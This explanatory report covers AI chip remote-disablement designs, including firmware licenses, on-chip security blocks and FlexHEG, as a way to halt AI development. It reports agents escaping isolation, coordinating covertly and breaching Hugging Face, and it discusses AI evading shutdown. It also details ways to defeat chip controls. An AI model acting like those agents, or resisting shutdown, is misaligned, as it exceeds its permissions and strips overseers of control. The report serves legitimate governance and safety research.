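# Remote disablement of AI chips as a way to stop AI development within hours

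## What it means to disable an AI chip remotely

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, which involves thousands of simultaneous multiplications and additions. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, an American company, sells to data centers. Remote disablement means making such a chip stop, or slow until it is useless, after a customer has bought and installed it, without anyone entering the building. Researchers have published several designs for this. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, already contains some of the parts these designs need, but there is no public evidence that any AI chip on sale has a working off-switch.

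### Why people look to the chips

AI chips are used for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Training a frontier model is far too much work for one chip, so developers split it among thousands, which constantly exchange results over fast links. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. The paper also estimates that a machine with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible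 AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free and nobody can recall afterwards. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters can be detected from their buildings and power draw, that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, that officials can count chips and measure their speed, and that a handful of firms make nearly all the advanced ones. A government that wanted to slow or stop AI development would have few other ways to do it.

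The case for being able to disable chips after they are sold rests largely on the possibility of a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within days to months. The classic statement of the idea is from 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement, and its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes AI systems taking over more of the research that produces the next AI systems, which then do the research faster. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth in automated research labor with the rising difficulty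 of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

Laws and lawsuits take longer than hours to take effect, and public pressure mostly works through them. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare their measures in advance, including options for pausing specific AI research workloads.

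Loss of control is a stronger reason than a tenfold speed-up for being able to halt AI development within hours. The speed-up alone does not require a halt that fast, because a day's delay would allow ten days of progress at today's rate, which is unwelcome but bearable. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure. If so, every hour before a halt gives such a system time to reach machines that the halt will not affect.

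Some researchers doubt that AI could advance so quickly that a halt would need to take effect within hours. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that disruptive innovation depends on empirical investigation, which takes time no matter how intelligent the AI is, and recommends restricting what AI systems may do and know instead of how capable they are. Chan and colleagues concede that a training run can last three months or more and that they have no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow progress. If the doubters are right, a halt that took a few weeks might work nearly as well as one that took a few hours.

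### A command, a license and a location check

The simplest mechanism is a shutdown command sent to the chip. An official decides to shut the chip down, a server sends the command, the data center's network passes it on, and the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls how a chip starts and runs) confirms that it is genuine and halts the chip. If any step fails, the shutdown fails. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, assume that hostile people and the AI model itself may both try to intercept or block an outside trigger, and they require the chip to check it cryptographically. That check prevents forged commands but does not ensure that a genuine one arrives. The owner can unplug a cable or set a firewall to discard the command, and some data centers have no outside connection because their operators isolate them to protect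 models from theft. A chip that receives no command keeps running, whether the command was blocked or never sent.

A license that expires reverses this default. A chip license is a digitally signed message that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work or run for a fixed time. Under offline licensing, the chip itself keeps count and stops or slows down when the license runs out. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes how the chip checks the license locally, so enforcement needs no network contact. This works like a dead-man's switch, such as the handle that a train driver must keep pressing for the train to move. The authorizer, the body that holds the secret keys and issues licenses, halts a chip by not issuing a new license. An owner who disconnects the chip from the network only prevents it from receiving its next license. Isolated sites can still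 take part because someone can carry licenses in by hand, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for renewal through such manual steps.

Licensing can delay a shutdown. If an authorizer issued a thirty-day license yesterday and wants the chip off today, it has to wait twenty-nine days or send a shutdown command that might not get through. A chip also stops whenever its license isn't renewed, whatever the reason, so a cyberattack on the authorizer or a lost key would shut down hospitals' AI tools along with everything else. A failed shutdown command has the opposite effect, leaving chips running that should have stopped.

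Location verification, the third mechanism, does not disable a chip by itself. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometers away, and timings from several servers narrow the area. The authorizer can then use either of the other two mechanisms, sending a shutdown command if the chip is in the wrong country or withholding its next license until it passes the check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls one such arrangement "region locking", in which a chip loses its functions if nobody can verify where it is. Location checks are more useful against smuggling than in a takeoff, when the dangerous chips may be in a legal data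 center at their documented location. In that case, a check helps mainly by letting an authorizer halt chips in some places and spare those in others.

Disabling a chip can mean slowing it down instead of shutting it off. Ma and Forzani object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose restricting the chip's memory system instead. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, single restrictions cut performance by up to 80 percent. That leaves at least 20 percent, which is a lot when the goal is to halt AI development during a takeoff. An owner with five times as many chips would recover the original performance.

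In public debate, "kill switch" can also mean a power to shut down AI models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train. The bill does not depend on any switch inside a chip.

### The parts that the designs share

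The licenses rely on digital signatures. The authorizer signs each license with a private key, which is a secret number. Every chip stores the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. The chip can use the public key to confirm that a signature is genuine, but nobody can use it to produce a new one. Changing a single digit of the license makes the signature invalid. Each license also names the chip it belongs to, so an owner cannot use one license on many chips.

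An owner who cannot forge a license may try to replace the firmware that requires one. Secure boot defends against this. Each time the chip starts, a small fixed program checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Personal computers have used secure boot for years.

Old licenses and firmware still have valid signatures, so an owner could feed last month's license to the chip again or reinstall an early firmware version with a known flaw. Rollback protection blocks both. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each new license has a higher number, and the chip rejects any license numbered lower than the last one it used. A chip can apply the same rule to firmware versions. Alternatively, the chip can generate a new random number, called a nonce, and accept only a license that contains it. The numbering method works only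 if the chip has memory that survives a power cut and that the owner cannot reset, which is harder to build than it sounds.

Attestation lets outsiders check whether all this is in place. The chip produces a report on its identity, firmware or current state and signs it with its own private key. Location checks depend on the same key, so if an owner could copy it out of the chip, a device in another country could impersonate the chip. Designers therefore want to keep keys, usage counters and license checks inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects its code and data from the operating system and even from the machine's owner.

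Much of the technology needed for remote disablement already exists. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot, attestation, a trusted execution environment, and counters that track how much work the chip does. Nvidia sells these features so that companies renting a machine in someone else's data center can trust it. Remote disablement would instead require them to withstand the customer's attempts to defeat them. Ansari therefore rates both off-switches built into chips and remote disablement as needing research and development, his grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

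### From export controls to off-switches

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These rules apply at the point of sale and give officials no way to confirm where a chip goes afterwards. Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. When the Bureau revised the rules in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to keep chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train a powerful model, but did not mention switching them off.

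In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a form of hardware-based remote enforcement in which a small co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chipmaker could run the system. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop working or lose performance. They also sketched a version in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start, and compared it to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorized person to open.

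They did not recommend building it. They called all mechanisms of this kind "highly speculative" and wrote that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Criminals or a misaligned AI system could use the off-switch against the computers it was meant to govern, and a government could abuse it. Their text omits most of the security engineering. The warning is more credible because it comes from people who otherwise favor using chips to govern AI. The reasons for it still hold despite what researchers have built since.

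Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a license enforced by firmware, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moved the switch into the silicon. Petrie's stated purpose was to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, which shaped expectations about how quickly they had to stop working. A smuggled chip that stops working three months after its last license has lost most of its value to the smuggler, but a fast takeoff could be over in that time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed using the same licenses as a "pause button" for AI development, which is a much more demanding use. US policy still relies mostly on rules about sale and access. In November 2026, CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported a temporary rule against foreign use of advanced chips through data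 centers in other countries. Congress is still considering a Chip Security Act that would make chipmakers track where their processors are.

### Three tests

Whether any of these mechanisms could halt AI development within hours depends on how quickly it stops the chips, what share of them it reaches, and how well it resists determined attempts to defeat it.

Stopping time is the interval between a decision to halt chips and the moment they halt. It excludes the time officials need to notice trouble and agree on what to do, which could easily be longer. The mechanism also affects how many governments must agree to a shutdown. If several governments must all sign each license, any one of them can stop the chips by withholding its signature, whereas if they must all sign a shutdown command, any one of them can keep the chips running.

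Remote disablement will not work on legacy chips, which were sold before a disablement mechanism existed or never received one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) projects that such chips will make up a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity through a long transition. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Counting from the end of 2026, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months years earlier, by the middle of 2028. Firmware updates could extend disablement to some chips already in use, if the chips accept the updates and their owners install them.

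How well a disabling mechanism holds up depends on who is trying to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale: attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and do not care who knows. A cloud company with a reputation to protect belongs near the bottom, and a state that has decided to race belongs at the top. A takeoff adds an opponent that people debating export controls rarely considered, the AI system running on the chips. Ma and Forzani assume that it can execute code and alter its own programs on the host machine but cannot change the silicon. Under that assumption, a license check in firmware is more exposed than one built into the silicon, because firmware is software that somebody has to be able to update.

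## Design studies: licenses enforced by firmware

A chipmaker can write new firmware in months and offer it to customers who already own the chip, while changing a chip's circuits takes years. Firmware is therefore the obvious starting point for anyone who wants remote disablement soon, even though it is less secure than circuits. The idea came from two reports that American research organizations published in January 2024, and a detailed design followed later that year.

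### The RAND and CNAS reports

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Both groups wanted export controls to keep working after the seller delivers a chip.

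Kulp and colleagues propose offline licensing, which would allow chips to be switched off remotely by withholding licenses. They also propose a separate mechanism called "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate only with a pre-approved group of chips, or only below a certain speed. This would keep buyers from combining many small systems into a supercomputer, but it would not disable the chips. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, gives an example of how offline licensing is meant to be used. If Nvidia sold 10,000 GPUs to a company in India and that company resold them to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the US government could refuse to issue more licenses, and the chips would become useless. Castro opposes the idea, partly because foreign customers would fear that Washington could shut down their computers.

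According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, RAND's scheme combines a license, a meter that measures what the chip does, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when it has no valid license. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, and modern GPUs already track many of these. The choice determines which users a license restricts. Chips in a large training run exchange a great deal of data, so metering that traffic would mostly affect big clusters and have little effect on someone using a single chip, while metering energy or running time would affect all users alike.

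The throttling action can shut the chip down completely or leave it running at reduced capacity. If an unlicensed chip kept 1 percent of its normal speed, an owner would need a hundred of them to replace one licensed chip, which would make training a frontier model impractical for almost anyone. But 100,000 chips at 1 percent would still do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed, enough to keep copies of a finished model running. Throttling that makes smuggling unprofitable might therefore be too weak in an emergency to contain an AI system that is already trained.

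CNAS calls its version an operating license. A dedicated security module on every high-performance data-center chip would block the chip unless it had valid, current firmware and an up-to-date license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Owners who benefit from a security flaw have a strong incentive not to install the chipmaker's fix, and a license alone would not make them. With the firmware check, their chips would stop working until they installed it.

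CNAS proposed introducing this system in stages. Exported chips would first receive an early operating license through a firmware update. Later chips would show evidence of tampering that inspectors could detect, and eventually chips would resist tampering well enough to make most inspections unnecessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between eighteen months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and warned that existing commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

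CNAS also suggested that governments could require these features now and leave them unused until a threat appeared, which would allow a rapid response. That works for some purposes, such as adding a new reporting rule, but it works badly for an emergency halt because a chip that does not yet require a license will keep running without one. The authorizer would first have to send the chip an instruction to require licenses, and the owner could block that instruction as easily as a shutdown command. Licensing can stop chips that are cut off from the network only if they already need licenses when the emergency begins.

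### Intel On Demand

Chip licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a system already in use. Under this scheme, Intel shipped some Xeon server processors with their accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as moving or compressing data, switched off. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* explains that customers could have them unlocked by applying to the company that sold the server, either permanently for a single payment or through a subscription.

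Intel appears to have abandoned its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. It archived the public repository for the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The feature had been available on the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that it is missing from the Xeon 6 line. TechRadar reported that Intel made no formal announcement and gave little explanation. Server buyers had complained about paying again for circuits inside processors they already owned, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the scheme was ever widely adopted.

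Intel On Demand is weak evidence that a license could halt an AI chip. A Xeon without a license still worked as a processor and lacked only the extras, so Intel never had to stop a whole chip against its owner's wishes. A bypass would have cost Intel only some revenue. On Demand is better evidence about the market. Customers disliked licensing even when it gave them something new, and a license that can only take performance away will appeal to them less. This is why both CNAS and the firmware design paper propose export permission as the reward for chipmakers. A company that adds licensing might be allowed to sell where it otherwise could not.

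### From license to halt

Petrie set out to design the simplest form of offline licensing that could be ready within a year. He wanted it to inconvenience approved owners as little as possible and to let later chips with stronger hardware security use the same licenses and approval process.

A license in Petrie's design is a small file that mainly lists the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the chip's identity number, and the license's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps the chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week.

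The design uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip probably has several clocks, so comparing them could expose an owner who tampers with one. But a regulator cannot tell from a cycle count what work a chip did, so it cannot use the count to spare harmless uses.

Once a chip has the new firmware, it goes through the following steps:

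1. The chip starts up, and secure boot confirms that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The firmware looks for a stored license. It accepts one only if the identity number matches the chip, the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no license qualifies, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.
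4. If a license qualifies, the chip records the license number in protected memory, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work.
5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The firmware contains the regulator's public key. If an owner replaced that key with their own to sign their own licenses, the manufacturer's signature would no longer match the firmware, and the chip would fail at step 1.

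Petrie would let a chip store several licenses so that work continues when one runs out, but each spare license lets the owner run the chip for longer after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Whenever the chip loses power, even in a power cut that affects an approved owner, it loses what remains of the current license. Preserving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite freely but the owner cannot, which is harder to provide than a counter that only goes up.

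The design covers license checking in much more detail than halting. Petrie warns that an attacker might find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison between meter and allowance, and suggests tying that comparison to an operation that the chip performs constantly and that is hard to disable. An attacker might also disable the halting mechanism itself, but Petrie writes only that the defenses will depend on how the chipmaker implements the mechanism. That is a fair answer from an outsider, since chipmakers do not publish the internal details he would need, but it means that the part of the design that would actually stop an AI system has not yet been worked out.

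### Licenses by email

Petrie describes how an air-gapped data center, one with no connection to any outside network, could get its licenses. The owner's staff would collect the chips' identity numbers and send the list to the regulator from an ordinary computer elsewhere, by email at the simplest or through a dedicated web portal. The regulator could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If satisfied with the answers, the regulator would sign a license for each chip, and someone could carry the files into the building on a portable drive.

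Email is safe enough for sending licenses, since each one is signed and works on only one chip. At a kilobyte each, licenses for 100,000 chips would take up about 100 megabytes. How to check licenses reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips is still an open research question, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a license, because they would be tempted to approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but that they could distribute approved licenses from the servers they already run. An emergency halt would then depend only on the regulator refusing to sign licenses, since neither the chipmaker nor the chip's owner could produce valid ones without its signature. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that a thief who stole one regulator's key could not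 issue licenses.

### What the chip needs, and what the H100 has

Petrie considers three security features essential: firmware verification (provided by secure boot), rollback protection, and protected memory for the chip's record of used licenses. Signing that record would not be enough, because the owner could copy it before using a license and restore the copy afterwards. The record has to be irreversible, like the minimum firmware version, which can only increase.

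Chips usually get this irreversibility from electronic fuses, links that firmware can burn out and nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which would cap the number of licenses it could accept in its lifetime and push regulators towards longer-lasting ones. If a chip has no unused fuse bits, he would have it require a license containing a fresh nonce each time it starts. This adds complexity, but it removes the need for a permanent record of old licenses. It would also make hoarding difficult, since nobody can obtain a license for a nonce that the chip has not yet generated.

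For the H100, Petrie relies on a product brief in which Nvidia describes "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" for one version of the chip. The brief does not mention licensing, but Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires the H100 to keep its minimum firmware version somewhere the owner cannot reset, so the chip must already have the kind of protected memory that licensing needs. The inference is sound, and Ansari's inventory of the chip's security features is consistent with it, though Petrie acknowledges that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of that memory is free.

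Owners could still get around licensing on chips that have these features. A chip will run any signed firmware at or above its minimum version, so if one release contains an exploitable mistake, an owner could avoid licensing permanently by never updating again. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and, if a mistake gets through, issuing a corrected version that raises the minimum, but this protects only the chips whose owners install it. He also acknowledges that a firmware-only system is vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware, though he expects these to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

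### Three months, six months, a year

Petrie estimates that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, new chips and chips already sold could have the firmware within twelve months. A hardware version would follow in new chips after two to four years.

Petrie calls these rough estimates and says that better ones would need information about the chips that is not public. He mainly compares licensing to a restriction that Nvidia introduced in 2021 to make some of its gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. He thinks licensing is probably simpler, because Nvidia had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a license check only has to count. A license check may well be simpler to write, but one that governments rely on in a crisis has to survive far more determined attacks than a limit on gaming cards, and most of the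 work could be in testing it. Petrie wants independent auditors and rewards for researchers who find flaws, because chipmakers would prefer a cheap system that does not disturb their customers.

The twelve-month estimate also depends on a chipmaker agreeing to do the work. Only the manufacturer can sign firmware that its chips will accept, so no government or outside engineer could release the update without its cooperation. The work also has to start at least a year before the emergency. If a takeoff lasts a few months, a project begun at its start will finish too late.

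### Updating chips already sold

New chips are the easier case, because the factory would load the licensing firmware and set the minimum version so that nothing older could run. For a chip already in a data center, the owner has to do both. The owner could go back to the old firmware until the minimum rises, so Petrie would have the chip attest to its minimum version. If today's attestation reports leave that number out, Nvidia would have to add it.

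If the owner refuses to update the firmware, the chip keeps working as before. The old firmware contains no license check, so the regulator cannot stop the chip by withholding a license. Petrie would prefer a law that compels owners to update. Failing that, he suggests that owners who refuse could lose their warranty and the favorable treatment that the Bureau of Industry and Security gives some buyers when they apply for more chips.

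These penalties would work best on large cloud companies, which buy new chips constantly and want to stay on good terms with the US government. Petrie notes that large companies own most AI chips, so an update installed only by cooperative owners might still cover much of the world's computing power. It would do little about smuggled chips, whose holders have no warranty or approved status to lose. A government that had decided to race ahead could also forbid its companies to install the update. Under CNAS's more modest plan, early firmware licenses would mainly be an extra precaution on exports already planned to countries with a high risk of diversion, where the seller can make the firmware a condition of the sale.

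A company might cooperate willingly for years because licenses arrive on time and cost it nothing, so its cooperation is tested only when the regulator withholds one. By then, refusing is much harder than it would have been at the start, because the chip already has the new firmware and will not run the old. The best time to persuade owners to install the firmware is therefore long before anyone wants to shut down their chips.

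### Whether anyone has built it

No chipmaker or independent researcher appears to have publicly described a working firmware license on an AI chip. Under the schedule Petrie published in 2024, a chipmaker that started then could have had the firmware ready in 2025. In December 2024, however, CNAS was still asking the US government to fund research on such mechanisms and reward companies for developing them. O'Gara and colleagues called research on hardware-based licensing for AI "nascent" in 2025, and Ma and Forzani reported in July 2026 that enforcement mechanisms remained "largely policy proposals".

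Nvidia sells licenses for some of its software, including a virtual-GPU product that divides one physical GPU among several users. According to Nvidia's documentation, software enforces the license in some setups, while others rely only on the contract. Enforcement controls access to a paid feature and does not disable the chip itself.

The lack of a prototype probably has more to do with incentives than with difficulty. Researchers outside a chipmaker cannot sign firmware for its chips, so alone they could only demonstrate the scheme on some other processor. Chipmakers could build the real thing but have little commercial reason to. Nvidia, whose cooperation matters most, says it wants "No kill switches" in its chips, as quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

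## Design studies: off-switches built into the chip

A firmware license depends on a single check, so an attacker who gets past that check has a working chip. Two designs published in 2025 use hardware to make the check harder to remove. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie, who also designed the firmware license, proposes building the check into the chip's circuits and repeating it thousands of times. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts one separate processor inside a tamper-detecting enclosure to enforce the rules. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

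### How a security block works

Petrie's design scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each is a small circuit that performs one function the chip needs and stops when its license runs out. In one simple example, the block is a junction on the chip's data routes that sends data left if the first digit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. When such blocks stop, data no longer reaches the circuits that need it, and the chip cannot finish its calculations.

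Every block goes through the same cycle, independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero. The allowance is the number of operations the block will still perform.
2. The block generates a nonce and sends it out of the chip. The owner forwards it to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce, and the owner passes the license back to the block.
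4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it receives a new license.

The circuits that carry nonces and licenses to and from the blocks need little protection, because altering a license in transit only makes it invalid, and withholding one leaves the block without the license it needs to run.

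The nonce prevents an owner from using a license twice. A block can generate it with a ring oscillator of about 70 transistors, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably. Each nonce is 128 bits long. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block used two licenses a day. After five years the blocks would have used about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new one matched any of them would be about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

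The block needs only the authorizer's public key to check a signature, so the chip holds no secret that an attacker could read out. The chipmaker builds the key into the layout of the circuit. The checking circuit makes up most of the block. Engineers have published a design that needs just under 9,000 logic gates for a widely used signature method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them.

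Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add defenses against attackers who monitor a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5 percent of the chip. The design work is a bigger burden, because engineers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout without slowing the chip. They would also have to get the blocks right before manufacture, because a faulty block could stop a customer's chip and a software update could not fix the circuit.

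Isolated data centers would also have to let data out regularly. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces whenever it renewed its licenses, or about a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. The simplest firmware license, by contrast, needs only the chip's identity number, which never changes. Petrie accepts that operators may worry about theft. Nonces are random and encrypted data looks random too, so a guard inspecting the file could not easily tell whether it also contained part of a stolen model.

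### Why breaking a few blocks is not enough

Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once while defenders must stop every attack. Removing the license check from one block leaves thousands of others disabled, so an attacker who wants a useful chip must free most of the blocks without breaking the functions they perform. Petrie would make this harder by placing the transistors that check the license right beside the ones that perform those functions, so that a slip while cutting into one damages the other.

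An attacker who physically modifies one chip still has to modify every other chip separately. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. With 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, that project would have to deal with 100 million blocks and could spend about ten dollars on each.

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. Which claim is closer to the truth depends on where the blocks are. AI chips contain many copies of the same computing core. If each block guards only its own core, an attacker who gets past the blocks in half the cores might be able to use half the chip, which is still valuable. If the blocks sit on routes that all the cores share, getting past half of them gains the attacker very little.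 An attacker could also write programs that use only the parts of the chip without any blocks. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check the layout and confirm that several blocks guard every path.

Thousands of blocks do not protect against a weakness they all share. A mistake in the circuit design would appear in every block. Someone with a stolen signing key or a mathematical method of forging signatures could produce licenses that every block accepts. Any of these could unlock many chips without physical tampering.

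### Blocks that rely on different things

Petrie addresses shared weaknesses by putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Each kind performs functions that the chip needs, so if an attacker defeats one kind, the others can still stop the chip. He also sketches three alternatives to the main design, each of which leaves out something that might fail.

One alternative block needs no random numbers because it makes each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licenses it has used. Random number generators are hard to prove unpredictable, and a dishonest manufacturer could rig one to repeat its output. The block keeps the count in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently. Daily licenses for five years would use about 2,000 antifuses. The blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies the high voltage, and an attacker who disabled that circuit might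 stop the count from advancing and reuse a license.

Another design avoids public keys because a powerful quantum computer might be able to work out a private key from the public one. Instead, the authorizer and the block share a secret 256-bit key and use it with the standard cipher AES-256, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers much better. But this means the chip contains a secret that an attacker could try to read out of the silicon. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an attacker who read one key could unlock only one block.

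The last design uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer fills each block with 10,000 random bits and gives the authorizer a copy. The nonce is a list of 50 positions, and a valid license consists of the bits at those positions. Each license reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, so Petrie would issue licenses monthly instead of daily and expects a block to need about 100 licenses in five years. By then the owner would know up to half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new license. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations, about 34 million, would take about a year at one guess per second.

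This estimate holds only if the owner keeps working on the same nonce. In Petrie's sketch, the block takes a second to generate a nonce, but there is no limit on how many it will generate. An owner could keep requesting new ones until one required mostly bits that had already been revealed. After five years, about one nonce in 300 would require 15 or fewer unknown bits, and at one guess per second the owner could try every combination within about nine hours. The block would therefore need a strict limit on new nonces.

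Mixing monthly and daily blocks would not delay a halt on an intact chip, because the chip cannot work once its daily blocks run out. The monthly blocks would matter only if someone had already defeated the daily ones.

### FlexHEG: one processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to let rival governments make promises about their AI work and prove they are keeping them, without showing each other their models. Switching chips off is only one of its uses. The idea came from co-author David Dalrymple, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned the work.

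The system adds a small computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. The two share a sealed enclosure with the chip's memory. Data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the chip, so it can record, encrypt or block them. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be open source so that any government can inspect it.

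The guarantee processor can stop the chip if its operating license runs out. It can also require the owner to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, and block the chip if the owner does not. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable remote off-switch, since an owner could block a shutdown command. The enclosure responds to tampering by erasing the chip's secret keys, and it can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

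Unlike the basic security block, FlexHEG can distinguish between kinds of work. It could, for example, limit the size of training runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which each guarantee processor counts its chip's arithmetic operations. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each performed. Listing the chips separately avoids counting the same work twice when data goes back and forth. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes. Once the total reached the limit, the processors would block the run.

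This would let an authorizer halt the training of new AI systems while hospitals and businesses kept using existing ones. It is less useful if the danger comes from a system already trained and running. Petrie and colleagues point out that a guarantee processor cannot detect what people do with the results. For example, it cannot detect whether a user searching software for security flaws means to fix them or exploit them.

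They also suggest a baseline ruleset of uses that the chip would always allow without a license. It might include work on small groups of chips and popular models that governments had approved as safe. This would limit how much a government could hurt chip owners by refusing licenses. It would also weaken an emergency halt, because under one version most chips that run finished models would not need a license. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, refusing licenses would not stop it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that irrevocable approval is risky and that nobody could reliably force owners to install a corrected baseline.

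### The enclosure and the network card

The enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting heat escape. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or cooling liquid would have to pass through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne discuss wrapping the chip in a fine conductive mesh and measuring its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. If the sensors detected a breach, the system could burn out the chip with a surge of stored electricity, close antifuses throughout it, or ignite a thin layer of reactive material on its surface.
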